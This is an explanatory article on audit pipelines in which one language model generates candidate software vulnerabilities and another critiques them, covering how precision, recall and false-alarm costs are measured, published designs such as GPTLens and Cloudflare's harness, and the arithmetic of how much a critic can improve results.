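# Generator and critic language models for finding software vulnerabilities

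## What a two-model audit does and how it is measured

A two-model audit uses language models, AI systems that read and write text and program code, to search software for security flaws. One model, the generator, reads the code and lists every possible flaw it finds. Each unconfirmed flaw is called a candidate. Another model, the critic, keeps, ranks or rejects each candidate. The harness is ordinary software that hands out tasks, passes candidates from the generator to the critic and stores the findings. A person then reads the candidates the critic has not rejected. The generator and critic can be the same model with different instructions, as in *Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

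Most bugs are only a nuisance, but some are vulnerabilities, which somebody can exploit to do damage. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. For example, an outsider could read private data, alter data or take the service down. The wording comes from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, an international effort that keeps a public catalogue of known flaws. Each CVE entry in the catalogue describes one vulnerability and carries a unique identifier so that, as the CVE Program's *Terminology* explains, people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. Researchers who test bug-finding tools often use CVE entries as an answer key.

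A security audit is a methodical search of a program for vulnerabilities. Specialists have mostly done this by hand. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) cites a price of $70,000 to $150,000 or more for a medium-sized service in decentralised finance, where lending and trading run as programs on a blockchain. Long before language models, auditors also used static analysers, conventional programs that search source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues compared 14 of these tools for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Evaluating Bug Finders* (2015). They point out that static analysis is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can get every case right. The tools therefore approximate, which leads them to miss some real flaws and raise some false alarms.

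### Counting right and wrong answers

A true positive is a real vulnerability that the audit reports, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is a reported flaw that does not exist, and a true negative is sound code that the audit does not flag.

*Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?* (David, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a full set of these counts from one of the earliest tests of language models as auditors. The team collected 52 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) that attackers had exploited, with total losses of about $956 million. For each contract, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each of 38 types of flaw, then compared its answers with the flaws used in the attack.

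| | Flaw played a part in the attack | Flaw played no known part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answered yes | 32 true positives | 740 false positives |
| GPT-4 answered no | 41 false negatives | 1,128 true negatives |

Precision is the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real, here 32 out of 772, or about 4%. The false discovery rate is the share of reports that are wrong, here about 96%. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the audit reports, here 32 out of 73, or 44%. None of these measures uses true negatives, which can't be counted when a model lists flaws in its own words instead of answering a fixed set of questions. The false positive rate does use them. It divides the 740 wrong reports by all 1,868 cases where the right answer was no, which gives 40%. The choice of which rate to publish matters because the same performance looks much better with a false positive rate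 of 40% than with a false discovery rate of 96%.

GPT-4 did only a little better than random guessing. The random baseline that David and colleagues ran alongside the models scored about 37 true positives and 962 false positives, a precision of just under 4%. It found slightly more of the real flaws than GPT-4, whose only advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 performed similarly, with 26 true positives and 578 false positives.

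Precision depends on the code as well as on the model. In a further experiment, David and colleagues wrote five small contracts that they believed to be sound, then planted two flaws in each for one round and fifteen in each for another. GPT-4 raised 38 false alarms in the first round and 37 in the second, but it found 2 of the 10 planted flaws in the first and 59 of the 75 in the second, so its precision rose from 5% to 61%. Better recall explains part of the rise, but most of it came from there being more flaws to find. Had GPT-4 caught 8 of the 10 flaws in the first round, its precision would still have been only 17%. Real software is more like the contracts with two flaws each because, as Delaitre and colleagues note, it has many places where a given flaw could occur and few where one does.

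Two further measures describe the critic alone. The retention rate is the share of true candidates that it keeps, and the false pass rate is the share of false candidates that it lets through. Suppose a critic had reviewed GPT-4's 772 candidates, kept 29 of the 32 true ones (a retention rate of 91%) and passed 74 of the 740 false ones (a false pass rate of 10%). Precision would have risen from 4% to 28%, and recall would have fallen from 44% to 40%. Even with this critic, which is capable by most standards, about seven in ten of the reports reaching a human would have been wrong.

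All these figures also depend on someone's judgment of what counts as a vulnerability. David and colleagues had only the flaws that attackers used, and they concede that the contracts could contain others, in which case some of the 740 answers counted as false were right. Hu and colleagues describe a contract in which GPT-4 flagged two real weaknesses, but one was counted as a false positive because it had no CVE entry. The choice of standard can affect the results more than anything else. When the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, reviewed 45 findings from an AI scanner, they accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and called another 36 "just bugs", according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug does.

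### Why recall is so hard to know

To measure precision, someone checks every report and records which ones were right. Measuring recall requires knowing which vulnerabilities the audit missed, and nobody has a full list for real code. Josh Aas (2026), of the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit that runs the Let's Encrypt certificate service, observes that a program contains a finite number of vulnerabilities and that its developers could in theory fix the last one, though they probably wouldn't know they had.

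Researchers have ways to work around the missing list of flaws, but each has drawbacks. Delaitre and colleagues name three properties of an ideal test set: enough varied code for meaningful statistics, a complete record of the flaws in it, and a resemblance to software that people use. They know of no set with all three. Large production programs lack a complete record, so recall cannot be computed on them. Programs with CVE entries have a partial record, usually too short for firm statistics. Synthetic programs with planted flaws have a complete record and can be produced in any number, but they are simpler than real code, and the analysers in the 2015 comparison were generally more precise on them than on two production programs. Synthetic sets also tend to pair every flawed sample with a repaired one. A tool that flagged everything in such a set would score 50% precision, far higher than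 it could on ordinary software.

Recall figures for language models nearly always measure the share of known or planted flaws that a model finds, and they may not carry over to the unknown flaws that an audit exists to find. Known flaws may also have been described in the model's training data, which is why David and colleagues wrote their own contracts.

Measuring the critic's retention rate requires knowing which of the generator's candidates are real vulnerabilities, including those the critic rejected. It doesn't require knowing what other vulnerabilities the code contains, but someone still has to check the rejected candidates by hand, which is the work the critic was meant to save.

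### What a false alarm costs

Obviously invalid vulnerability reports are quick to close, but Casey Ellis (2026) writes in *Needle problem?* that plausible ones can take a skilled person an hour to rule out. Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty company Bugcrowd (bug bounties pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports), cites figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but even at the lower share, ruling out these reports would take about 2,400 hours a month, or roughly fifteen engineers working full time.

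Small projects have less time to check reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or between one and a half and twelve hours of work in total. Some of those people had perhaps three hours a week for the project. Only about 5% of the submissions in the first half of 2025 were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of all submissions were obvious AI junk, and he complained about junk written by humans as well.

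Running a model costs little compared with reviewing its findings. Contrast Security, a company that sells application-security tools, has circulated an example that Stenberg quotes in a later talk. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings, which would take $128,000 of engineers' time to review at half an hour each. The company has an interest in that comparison, and the half hour is an assumption. Still, the review estimate would have to be about 400 times too high for the two costs to be equal.

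False alarms can also cause misses. Delaitre and colleagues mention that annoyed reviewers may switch off an analyser's noisy rules, so the real flaws those rules would have caught go unreported.

None of this is a good reason to tune the generator to report fewer candidates. Ellis writes, "A false positive costs you an hour. A false negative costs you the bug." A critic can remove a bad candidate later, but it can't assess a good one that the generator never raised. David and colleagues found the same trade-off in their test, where asking about more types of flaw gave the model more chances to be right and many more to be wrong.

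### Report quality in 2025 and 2026

The 4% precision of 2023 is out of date. Aas wrote in July 2026 that the model-written vulnerability reports projects received in 2025 were mostly slop, or worthless machine-made text, but that such a report in 2026 probably points to a real bug that deserves a look. Aas adds that the reports still commonly misjudge a flaw's severity or whether an attacker could exploit it.

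Curl's experience is consistent with this. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop had stopped being a problem, that the rate of reports had doubled since 2025, and that the project was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities. Almost all reports now showed signs of AI help. Better models are the most likely explanation for much of this, but curl had also closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026, which removed the main incentive to submit worthless reports in the hope of payment. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

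Better reports have not reduced the work of handling them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk in October, Stenberg (2026) writes that each issue takes hours to days and that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. He describes AI as "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context, so people must work out whether a real bug is also a vulnerability. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, concludes more generally that the bottleneck has moved from finding potential issues to deciding which are real.

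A generator's raw output is noisier than an inbox, which contains only what reporters chose to send. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications, spent several months running security-focused models on its own code, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it ran on more than fifty repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a model asked to find bugs will find them "whether the code has any or not". Findings hedged with words like "possibly" and "potentially" vastly outnumber the solid ones. False positives were more frequent in projects written in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves and can make kinds of errors that safer languages rule out.

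Cloudflare gives no counts, so this is one engineering team's impression. It fits the 2023 figures, in which GPT-4 flagged about fifteen types of flaw per contract when the attacks had involved one or two. Cloudflare also found that Mythos Preview produced fewer hedged findings than its predecessors and gave clearer steps for reproducing a flaw, so the tendency has weakened as models have improved.

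Cloudflare tunes its generators to over-report, accepting more noise so that they miss less. A second agent then tries to disprove each finding before it reaches the human queue. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft shows how much filtering raw output can need. It turned thousands of AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

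## Published designs for the generator and the critic

Having one model over-report vulnerabilities and another filter the reports goes back at least to 2023, when Hu and colleagues built GPTLens, a system for auditing smart contracts. They designed it around a tradeoff in how random a model's output is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next fragment of text from a set of weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At temperature 0 it almost always picks the most likely one, so repeated runs give nearly the same answer. At higher temperatures the answers vary more and each is less reliable, but a large batch is more likely to contain a correct one.

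Hu and colleagues cite a test of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. With 100 attempts at each programming problem, its success rate was 13 percentage points higher at a temperature of 0.8 than at 0.2. But the test counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked, and the testers had an answer key to identify the attempts that did. Auditors of new code have no answer key, so GPTLens uses the critic to judge the generator's answers instead.

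### How GPTLens divides the work

The generator in Hu and colleagues' design is one or more runs of GPT-4 at temperature 0.7, which they call auditors. Each auditor reads the contract independently and lists up to a fixed number of flaws. Each listed flaw includes the function concerned, its code and the auditor's reasoning. The auditors get no list of flaw types, so they can report flaws outside the usual categories.

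The auditors are told to look for severe flaws that an attacker could exploit in practice and profit from, which hardly encourages over-reporting. The breadth of their findings comes from the temperature, the number of auditors, and the second and third guesses each one is allowed.

The critic is GPT-4 again, run at temperature 0 with a prompt that describes it as "meticulous and harsh". It scores every candidate for correctness, severity and profitability (how much an attacker stands to gain) and explains each score. The harness then sorts the candidates by score and outputs the top one or few. The severity and profitability scores are meant to lower the rank of real weaknesses that nobody would bother to exploit. Hu and colleagues used a single critic at a low temperature so that every candidate would be judged by the same standard.

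Hu and colleagues use GPT-4 as both the auditor and the critic. They argue that GPT-4 can catch its own mistakes because the critic has the easier job. An auditor must search a whole contract, while the critic only has to assess a flaw already reported in a particular function.

### A worked case: CVE-2018-19830

Hu and colleagues publish the full output for one contract, which manages a digital token and appears in the CVE catalogue as CVE-2018-19830. The flaw is a misnamed constructor, the code that runs once when a contract is created. This constructor was meant to set the owner and the supply of tokens. The contract used a version of the Solidity language that treated a function as the constructor if it had the same name as the contract. The contract was named BAFCToken but the function was named UBSexToken, so it became an ordinary function that anybody could call to make themselves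 the owner.

One auditor was allowed up to three answers and produced three candidates. Two were alleged race conditions, errors in which the result depends on the order of two operations.

| Function | Auditor's claim | Critic's response | Correctness | Severity | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `approve` | A person allowed to spend someone else's tokens could act just before the limit changes and so spend more | The function already requires the limit to go back to zero before a new one is set | 3 | 0 | 0 |
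| `transferFrom` | The spending limit could change between the moment the function reads it and the moment the tokens move | Ethereum completes each transaction before it starts the next | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| `UBSexToken` | The name does not match the contract's, so anyone can call the function and take ownership | Agrees with the reasoning and calls the problem severe | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The critic was right to give both claims low scores. The auditor had overlooked a condition in the first line of the function that makes the first claim false. The second claim is false because of how Ethereum works, which the critic had to know without being told.

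The three nines are less impressive than they look. According to Hu and colleagues, the critic worked from the candidate, the function's code and the auditor's reasoning. The contract's name does not appear in that code, so the critic apparently accepted the decisive fact without being able to check it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their critic relies heavily on the auditors' reasoning. That makes it easy to confirm a true candidate that is well argued, but would make it hard to catch an auditor that was confidently wrong about code elsewhere in the contract.

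GPTLens found the known flaw more often than a single auditor did, but the test covered only 13 contracts, and Hu and colleagues left most of the design's settings untested. The largest version had two auditors with three answers each, because limits on prompt length prevented anything larger. They expected that longer lists of answers would have to be split into batches, and warned that scores might be inconsistent between batches. They did not compare temperatures or try a critic that had not seen the auditors' reasoning.

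They also describe no minimum score. A ranking always puts something first, which didn't matter in the test because every contract had a known flaw. On a contract without flaws, the highest-scoring false positive would rank first unless the auditors had returned nothing.

### Cloudflare's discovery harness

By 2026 large companies were building the same division of labour into their tools. Cisco's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* describes a published specification with eight core roles, including separate Detector, Triager and Validator roles. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a scanner the company sells, which re-examines each result to prove or disprove it. Cloudflare has explained its system in much more detail.

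Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) traces the system back to a "skill", about 450 lines of written instructions for a coding agent (a model that can read files, run commands and act on the results). The skill already had hunters, which tried to break the code, and validators, which tried to disprove the hunters' findings. Its main weakness was that everything ran in one session. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is full, earlier material gets compressed or lost, including flaws the agent has already found. Cloudflare estimated in May 2026 that a single session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the code.

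Cloudflare's engineers therefore gave each phase its own agents, stored all results in a database and aimed to have every agent use less than a quarter of its context window. The harness has eight stages. Within about six weeks, it could cover 128 repositories.

| Stage | What happens | What it is meant to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Three agents map the code, its entry points and the places where untrusted data comes in | Later agents share the same picture of the system and wander less |
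| Hunt | Many hunters search in parallel, each for one class of attack in one area | Narrow questions produce better candidates |
| Validate | Ordinary code checks the form of each candidate, then a separate agent tries to disprove it | Removes noise that a hunter would miss when reviewing its own work |
| Gapfill | New hunts go to areas and attack classes with thin coverage | Offsets the model's drift towards kinds of attack that have already paid off |
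| Dedup | Code and agents merge candidates that share a root cause | One flaw produces one record |
| Trace | An agent follows the flawed code into other repositories that use it | Shows whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw |
| Feedback | Rejected candidates and shallow runs lead to rewritten instructions for queued hunts | Later hunts are better aimed |
| Report | A script writes up the results | People get a readable report without another model's involvement |

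The stages from Gapfill onwards run in a loop while the hunt goes on, so a flaw found late still goes through validation and tracing.

#### The hunters

Most of the harness's recall comes from the number and variety of its hunts. It has about ten built-in attack classes, and the Recon agent can add others that suit the repository. In the version Cloudflare described in May, around fifty hunters typically ran at once. If a hunter finds something suspicious outside its assignment, it can start a sibling agent to investigate while it continues its own task. The hunters also report minor weaknesses, because an attacker might combine several into something serious.

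One rule especially encourages over-reporting. When a hunter finishes without any candidates, the harness marks the run as shallow and repeats it. This guards against hunters that crash or give up early, but it also repeats thorough runs that found nothing. Such a rule only makes sense if a strict critic checks the candidates afterwards.

Another rule has the opposite effect by requiring a hunter to state its threat model before filing a candidate: who the attacker is, and which boundary the attack crosses or which assumption it breaks. The form puts these fields first so that the hunter cannot describe the flaw and then invent an attacker to fit. Cloudflare introduced the rule to eliminate empty findings, such as a report that a user with write access to the database can write to it.

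Cloudflare also gave its hunters access to Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, but the hunters never used it in a month of runs. They read and ran the code instead, and Cloudflare now advises others not to add static analysis early.

#### The critic

Validation begins with ordinary code, which checks that the files a candidate cites exist and that its proposed test and patch are at least well formed. This catches outright fabrications with little compute and without a model's judgment. A single agent, isolated from the hunter, then re-reads the source and tries to show that the candidate is wrong.

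Cloudflare's critic cannot file findings of its own. Cloudflare says that the critic's only job should be to try to disprove the hunter's theory, and that a hunter left to grade its own work would approve everything. If the critic notices a different, real flaw while reading the code, that flaw will stay unreported unless a hunter finds it too. Cloudflare does not discuss this drawback.

The Feedback stage also makes the critic's mistakes matter more, because the critic's rejections shape the instructions for later hunts. If the critic wrongly rejected one kind of flaw, the harness could look for that kind less often.

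Cloudflare gives reasons for these design choices but no controlled comparison. It wrote in May that setting two agents against each other is "way more effective" than telling one agent to be careful, but did not say how much more effective or on what code. When its engineers change a prompt, they test it on a repository held back for that purpose and track how many combinations of area and attack class the harness covers. This measures the breadth of the search but not its accuracy.

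Cloudflare's engineers advise newcomers to start with only Recon, Hunt and Validate, a database, and a critic that cannot file findings, which suggests that they consider these parts essential.

### A second judgment, about production

Candidates that survive validation go into a second system, which also receives findings from another Cloudflare harness. This system first looks for duplicates among all its findings. A thousand findings make almost half a million pairs, so having a model compare every pair would soon become impractical. Ordinary code therefore shortlists likely matches for each finding, based on details such as the files and functions involved, and an agent examines only the shortlist.

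Another agent then judges whether the flaw matters in the live service. It reads configuration files, internal documentation, tickets and the history of the code to learn how Cloudflare runs the software, and it checks whether the latest version still contains the flaw. It separates flaws that an attacker could exploit now from those that are real but dormant and those filed against the wrong component. A third agent prepares a fix, which a person must review before it is applied.

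A flaw can be real even if no attacker can reach it. Cloudflare reports that models do better when asked separately whether the code is buggy and whether an attacker can reach the bug, because each question is narrower than the two combined.

The second system uses a different model from the first. Cloudflare hopes that a model with different training will not share the first one's blind spots, and it wants to be able to replace either model if a supplier changes or withdraws it. In May, Cloudflare said that the critic between the first finding and the queue also used a different model. The June account describes one model for the whole discovery harness and a different one only in the second system, so the first critic now seems to use the same model that produced the findings.

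Cloudflare calls the second model an "unbiased" third party, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Two models trained on much of the same public code may well make some of the same mistakes. The production judge is also a different model from the first critic and has information about the live service that the first critic lacked. If the judge catches an error, readers can't tell from Cloudflare's account which of these differences was responsible.

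### Anthropic's setup for Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a far simpler arrangement that Anthropic's researchers used to look for unknown flaws in open source software. They put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. There they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Mythos Preview as the model, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that was essentially a request to find a vulnerability.

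The agent reads the code to identify a possible bug, then runs the program to check whether the bug is real. It repeats these steps as needed. It ends by either stating that it found no bug or writing a report with steps to reproduce the bug and a proof of concept, which is an input or test that triggers the bug when the program runs.

To increase recall, the researchers run many such agents, and each focuses on a different file so that they don't all find the same bug. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that handles logins or processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files and work down.

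The rating saves money, but the model assigns it before anyone has looked for a flaw. Files with low ratings are searched later, so the budget may run out before a vulnerability in one of them is found. Carlini and colleagues do not report how often serious bugs turned up in files that the model had rated low.

After the search, a new instance of Mythos Preview receives each report and the question "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?" This critic's main task is to judge importance. Carlini and colleagues say the step lets them drop bugs that are technically valid but would cause a minor problem for one user in a million. They had less need of a critic to tell real bugs from imaginary ones because they mostly looked for memory errors, which software can detect reliably while a program runs. Anthropic then sends the most severe remaining bugs to professional reviewers, who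 check them before the software's maintainers hear about them.

The question is much milder than the prompts in the other systems. It does not include instructions to assume the report is wrong or to look for reasons to reject it, and the critic is the same model as the generator. Carlini and colleagues did not publish results for a harsher wording, a different critic model, or the same reports without the final step. The design's success could be due almost entirely to a strong generator and the ability to run the code.

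### Whether the generator should check itself

In Anthropic's setup, the generator does much of its own checking before the critic sees anything. Eugene Yan, who works at Anthropic and has helped security teams use its models, warns in his talk *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (2026) that this may lower recall, because an agent that has to argue for and against every candidate may start leaving some out.

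Anthropic's written guide to the same method, which traeai's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全* reproduces, reports that when Anthropic had its discovery agents also verify their own findings, the agents threw out real vulnerabilities that a separate verifier would have confirmed. The guide gives no count, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the observation is more specific than most of the reasons given for separating discovery from verification.

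Yan recommends giving the generator the tools a security engineer would use, so that it can test things. Running a program to explore a suspicion is different from having to win an argument about it, but the two may be hard to keep separate in practice. If an agent tries to trigger a real flaw, fails and concludes that the code is sound, it leaves no record of the flaw for a critic to review. To avoid this, the guide lets discovery agents report suspected flaws they cannot reproduce, marked as unproven.

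### What the critic gets to see

The GPTLens critic reads the auditors' reasoning and relies on it. Yan would instead have the verifier start in a fresh container, with the claimed flaw but none of the generator's reasoning or working, and assume that the claim is false. The worry is that a model shown a fluent argument will tend to go along with it. In Yan's example, a small order-lookup service, the verifier is told only which line of code is suspect.

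Withholding the argument can also lead the critic to reject a real vulnerability. Some flaws make sense only when several distant pieces of code are considered together, and a critic that has to rediscover the connection may fail. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a Windows vulnerability that spanned six source files. The best evidence for it was a correct version of the same operation elsewhere in the code, which showed what the faulty version had left out. A critic that received only a line number would have had to find that evidence itself.

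Cloudflare's public version of its skill, *security-audit*, uses a compromise. It requires six details for every candidate vulnerability: the less trusted party, the input that party supplies, the control that should have stopped it, the boundary it crosses, who or what is harmed, and the concrete result. This gives the critic separate claims to test and less of a narrative that could sway it. It seems the most sensible of the three approaches, though neither Cloudflare nor Yan nor Hu and colleagues report testing the same critic with and without the reasoning.

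Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, uses debate to assess candidate vulnerabilities. Auditor agents pass on each candidate with a hypothesis and evidence, and a second group of agents argues for and against the claim that an attacker could reach and exploit it. The strongest models do the heavy reasoning, while distilled models, which are smaller and cheaper and learn from the output of larger ones, do much of the debating. A second leading model serves as an independent check.

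In MDASH, Microsoft treats a candidate as more credible when a debater cannot refute it. The increase in credibility should depend on the debater, because a small model's failure to find a counterargument is weak evidence that none exists. Microsoft publishes results for MDASH as a whole but not for the debate stage alone.

### Scores, verdicts and open questions

The systems also differ in what the critic outputs. GPTLens produces scores and a ranking, which suits a reviewer who has time for only the ten most promising candidates, but it doesn't set a cutoff for which candidates deserve attention. Yan's verifier and Anthropic's final step either confirm each candidate or don't. If too many weak candidates still get through, traeai's copy of the guide suggests running several independent verifiers and taking a majority vote.

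A critic that can only keep or reject a candidate has to guess when the code doesn't contain enough information to decide. For example, a flaw may be harmless as long as a firewall in front of the service blocks a certain kind of request, but the firewall's settings may not be in the repository. Cloudflare's harness therefore has a third verdict, "needs repro", for plausible-looking candidates that a person must reproduce before anyone relies on them.

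Cloudflare's public *security-audit-skill* defines its verdicts more precisely. A confirmed finding needs a complete trace through the source and an observed result, and a rejected one is a candidate that the critic has disproved. If a candidate depends on an unknown fact, the critic marks it as needing validation and must name the exact fact that is missing. The critic may not give such a candidate a severity rating, so that an unproven guess isn't prioritized because it sounds serious.

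Agents in the full harness can also request help from people. For example, if a critic needs a virtual machine with a particular operating system to confirm a flaw, it adds a request to a shared list, and the harness reruns the task once a person has supplied the machine.

The third verdict protects the retention rate because a critic that is unsure no longer has to reject the candidate. The skill also limits the damage from wrong rejections. According to Cloudflare, a rejection in one run blocks only the same claim about unchanged code in the next. Later hunters still search that area, and new evidence reopens the claim. However, people have to review the unresolved candidates by hand, so a critic that used the third verdict too freely would leave them with most of the work.

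## The theory: what a second judgement can and cannot add

A critic's effect on an audit depends on three numbers: the share of the generator's candidates that are real (p), the critic's retention rate (s) and its false pass rate (f). Out of N candidates, pN are real and the critic keeps spN of them. The other (1 − p)N are false, and it lets through f(1 − p)N. Precision after filtering is the number of real findings left divided by the number of all findings left, and N cancels out:

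precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If the generator flags a share r of the real vulnerabilities in the code and the critic accepts a share s of those, the audit's recall is rs.

Suppose a generator produces 100 candidates, of which 20 are real, and the critic has a retention rate of 95% and a false pass rate of 20%. On average, the critic keeps 19 of the 20 real candidates and 16 of the 80 false ones. Precision rises from 20% to 54%, and the audit loses 5% of the real candidates. If only 5 of the 100 candidates are real, the same critic keeps an average of 4.75 real ones and 19 false ones, so precision rises from 5% to only 20%.

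The calculation is easier to follow with odds, the ratio of real findings to false ones. Filtering multiplies the odds by s/f, which is 4.75 for this critic. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 1.2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 4. If s and f are equal, the odds stay the same and the critic does no better than discarding candidates at random.

When the critic already keeps most real candidates, precision is much more sensitive to f than to s, which mainly affects recall. In the first example, halving f to 10% would raise precision from 54% to 70%, while raising s to 100% would raise it only to 56%.

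Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to software that monitors computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. In one example, a site logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. A detector that flagged all 20, and only one in every 100,000 harmless records, would also raise about 10 false alarms a day, a third of its total.

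The table gives the highest false pass rate that a critic with a 95% retention rate can have and still reach a given precision.

| Share of candidates that are real | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

A second critic would multiply the odds again, but only to the extent that its mistakes differed from the first one's.

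The formulas assume that the critic judges each candidate separately. Judging candidates in groups gave worse results in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to check the findings of a conventional scanner that probes a running web application for flaws. The scanner had grouped 91 findings into about 30 alerts, so rejecting an alert also discarded any real flaws grouped with the false ones. When the model judged every finding individually, the share of false positives it removed rose from 43% to 48%, and it discarded fewer real flaws. This is a good reason to merge duplicates after validation, as Cloudflare's harness does.

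### How widely the generator should search

Since s cannot exceed 1, a critic can lower recall but never raise it. This is the main reason to tune the generator to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible.

But a wider search usually lowers p. Hu and colleagues ran GPTLens's auditor three times on each of 13 contracts. When limited to one answer, it named the known flaw in 13 of the 39 trials. When allowed up to three, it gave at least one right answer in 25 trials, but an answer picked at random was right in only 7.

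The next table applies the critic from the first example to three searches of an imaginary program with 25 vulnerabilities.

| Search | Candidates | Real candidates | Real findings kept | False findings kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 2 | 83% | 38% |
| Wide | 100 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 54% | 76% |
| Very wide | 400 | 22 | 20.9 | 75.6 | 22% | 84% |

Going from the narrow search to the wide one adds 9.5 real findings and 14 false ones, which most projects would accept. The very wide search adds about two more real findings and 60 more false ones, or roughly 31 false alarms for each extra flaw. At Ellis's figure of an hour per false alarm, each extra flaw takes most of a working week to find. That may be worthwhile for a severe flaw in an operating system, but hardly for a minor one in a small project. A critic with half the false pass rate would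 halve that time, so how widely a generator should search depends on how good its critic is.

Running the generator more often doesn't remove this limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies systems that generate many answers to a problem and submit one that a verifier accepts. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts some answer, but the chance of submitting a correct answer to a given problem never exceeds ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already shown that an imperfect verifier imposes such a ceiling. An audit reports every candidate the critic accepts, so more runs can lengthen the report without making its findings more reliable.

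Iyengar also describes a filter that lowered a coding agent's success rate. With one attempt at each problem, the agent succeeded 32.5% of the time. Adding a verifier that rejected low-scoring patches reduced the rate to 25.1%, because the verifier discarded some correct patches and the agent had nothing to replace them with. Similarly, if only one run of the generator finds a real vulnerability and the critic rejects it, no other run's report can replace it.

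This arithmetic doesn't show that a critic does anything a stricter generator couldn't. As Axelsson points out, a detector that flags more events catches more intrusions but raises more false alarms. Similarly, telling a generator to report only high-confidence findings reduces false alarms but misses more flaws. A critic is worth adding only if the pair achieves better precision than the generator alone could at the same recall. The usual reason for expecting this is that checking a flaw is easier than finding one.

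### Whether checking is easier than finding

Hu and colleagues base GPTLens on this argument and also cite the success of generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, makes fake samples, such as images, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The two networks improve by training against each other, and the discriminator learns from samples labelled real or fake.

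The comparison with GANs is weak. GPTLens doesn't train its auditor and critic against each other. The critic's verdicts don't change the auditor, and the critic gets no feedback on which of its past verdicts were right. Hu and colleagues cite GANs to show that a simple discriminator can train a sophisticated generator, but GPTLens needs a critic that judges finished answers correctly. In the ideal end state of GAN training, the discriminator can no longer tell real samples from fakes, which would make it useless as a critic.

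The argument that the critic has the smaller task holds up better. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the static-analysis company Semgrep, describes a test of five models on two operating-system flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Each model had eight attempts per task. When given the whole file, none of the models fully identified either flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times, but when given only the faulty function, it identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed that flaw in all eight attempts even when given only the function. According to Semgrep, models could find the flaws reliably once they were told how the flaws worked. Semgrep has a commercial interest in this result because it sells tools that narrow a search, and newer models would probably do better on whole files, but the large difference for Opus is still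 hard to dismiss.

All the code in Semgrep's test was vulnerable, so it measured how well models recognise real flaws but not how well they reject false ones. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published by the security company AISLE, reports a small test of both. In April 2026, six inexpensive models each examined a faulty FreeBSD function three times, then its repaired version three times. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12 of 18. A critic with those rates would multiply the odds that a flagged flaw is real by only 1.5, raising 20% precision to 27%. Fort suspects that the prompt biased the models towards finding flaws, and one model got all six of its runs right. Even so, the test shows that a critic can have a perfect record on vulnerable code and still be very poor at telling real flaws from false ones.

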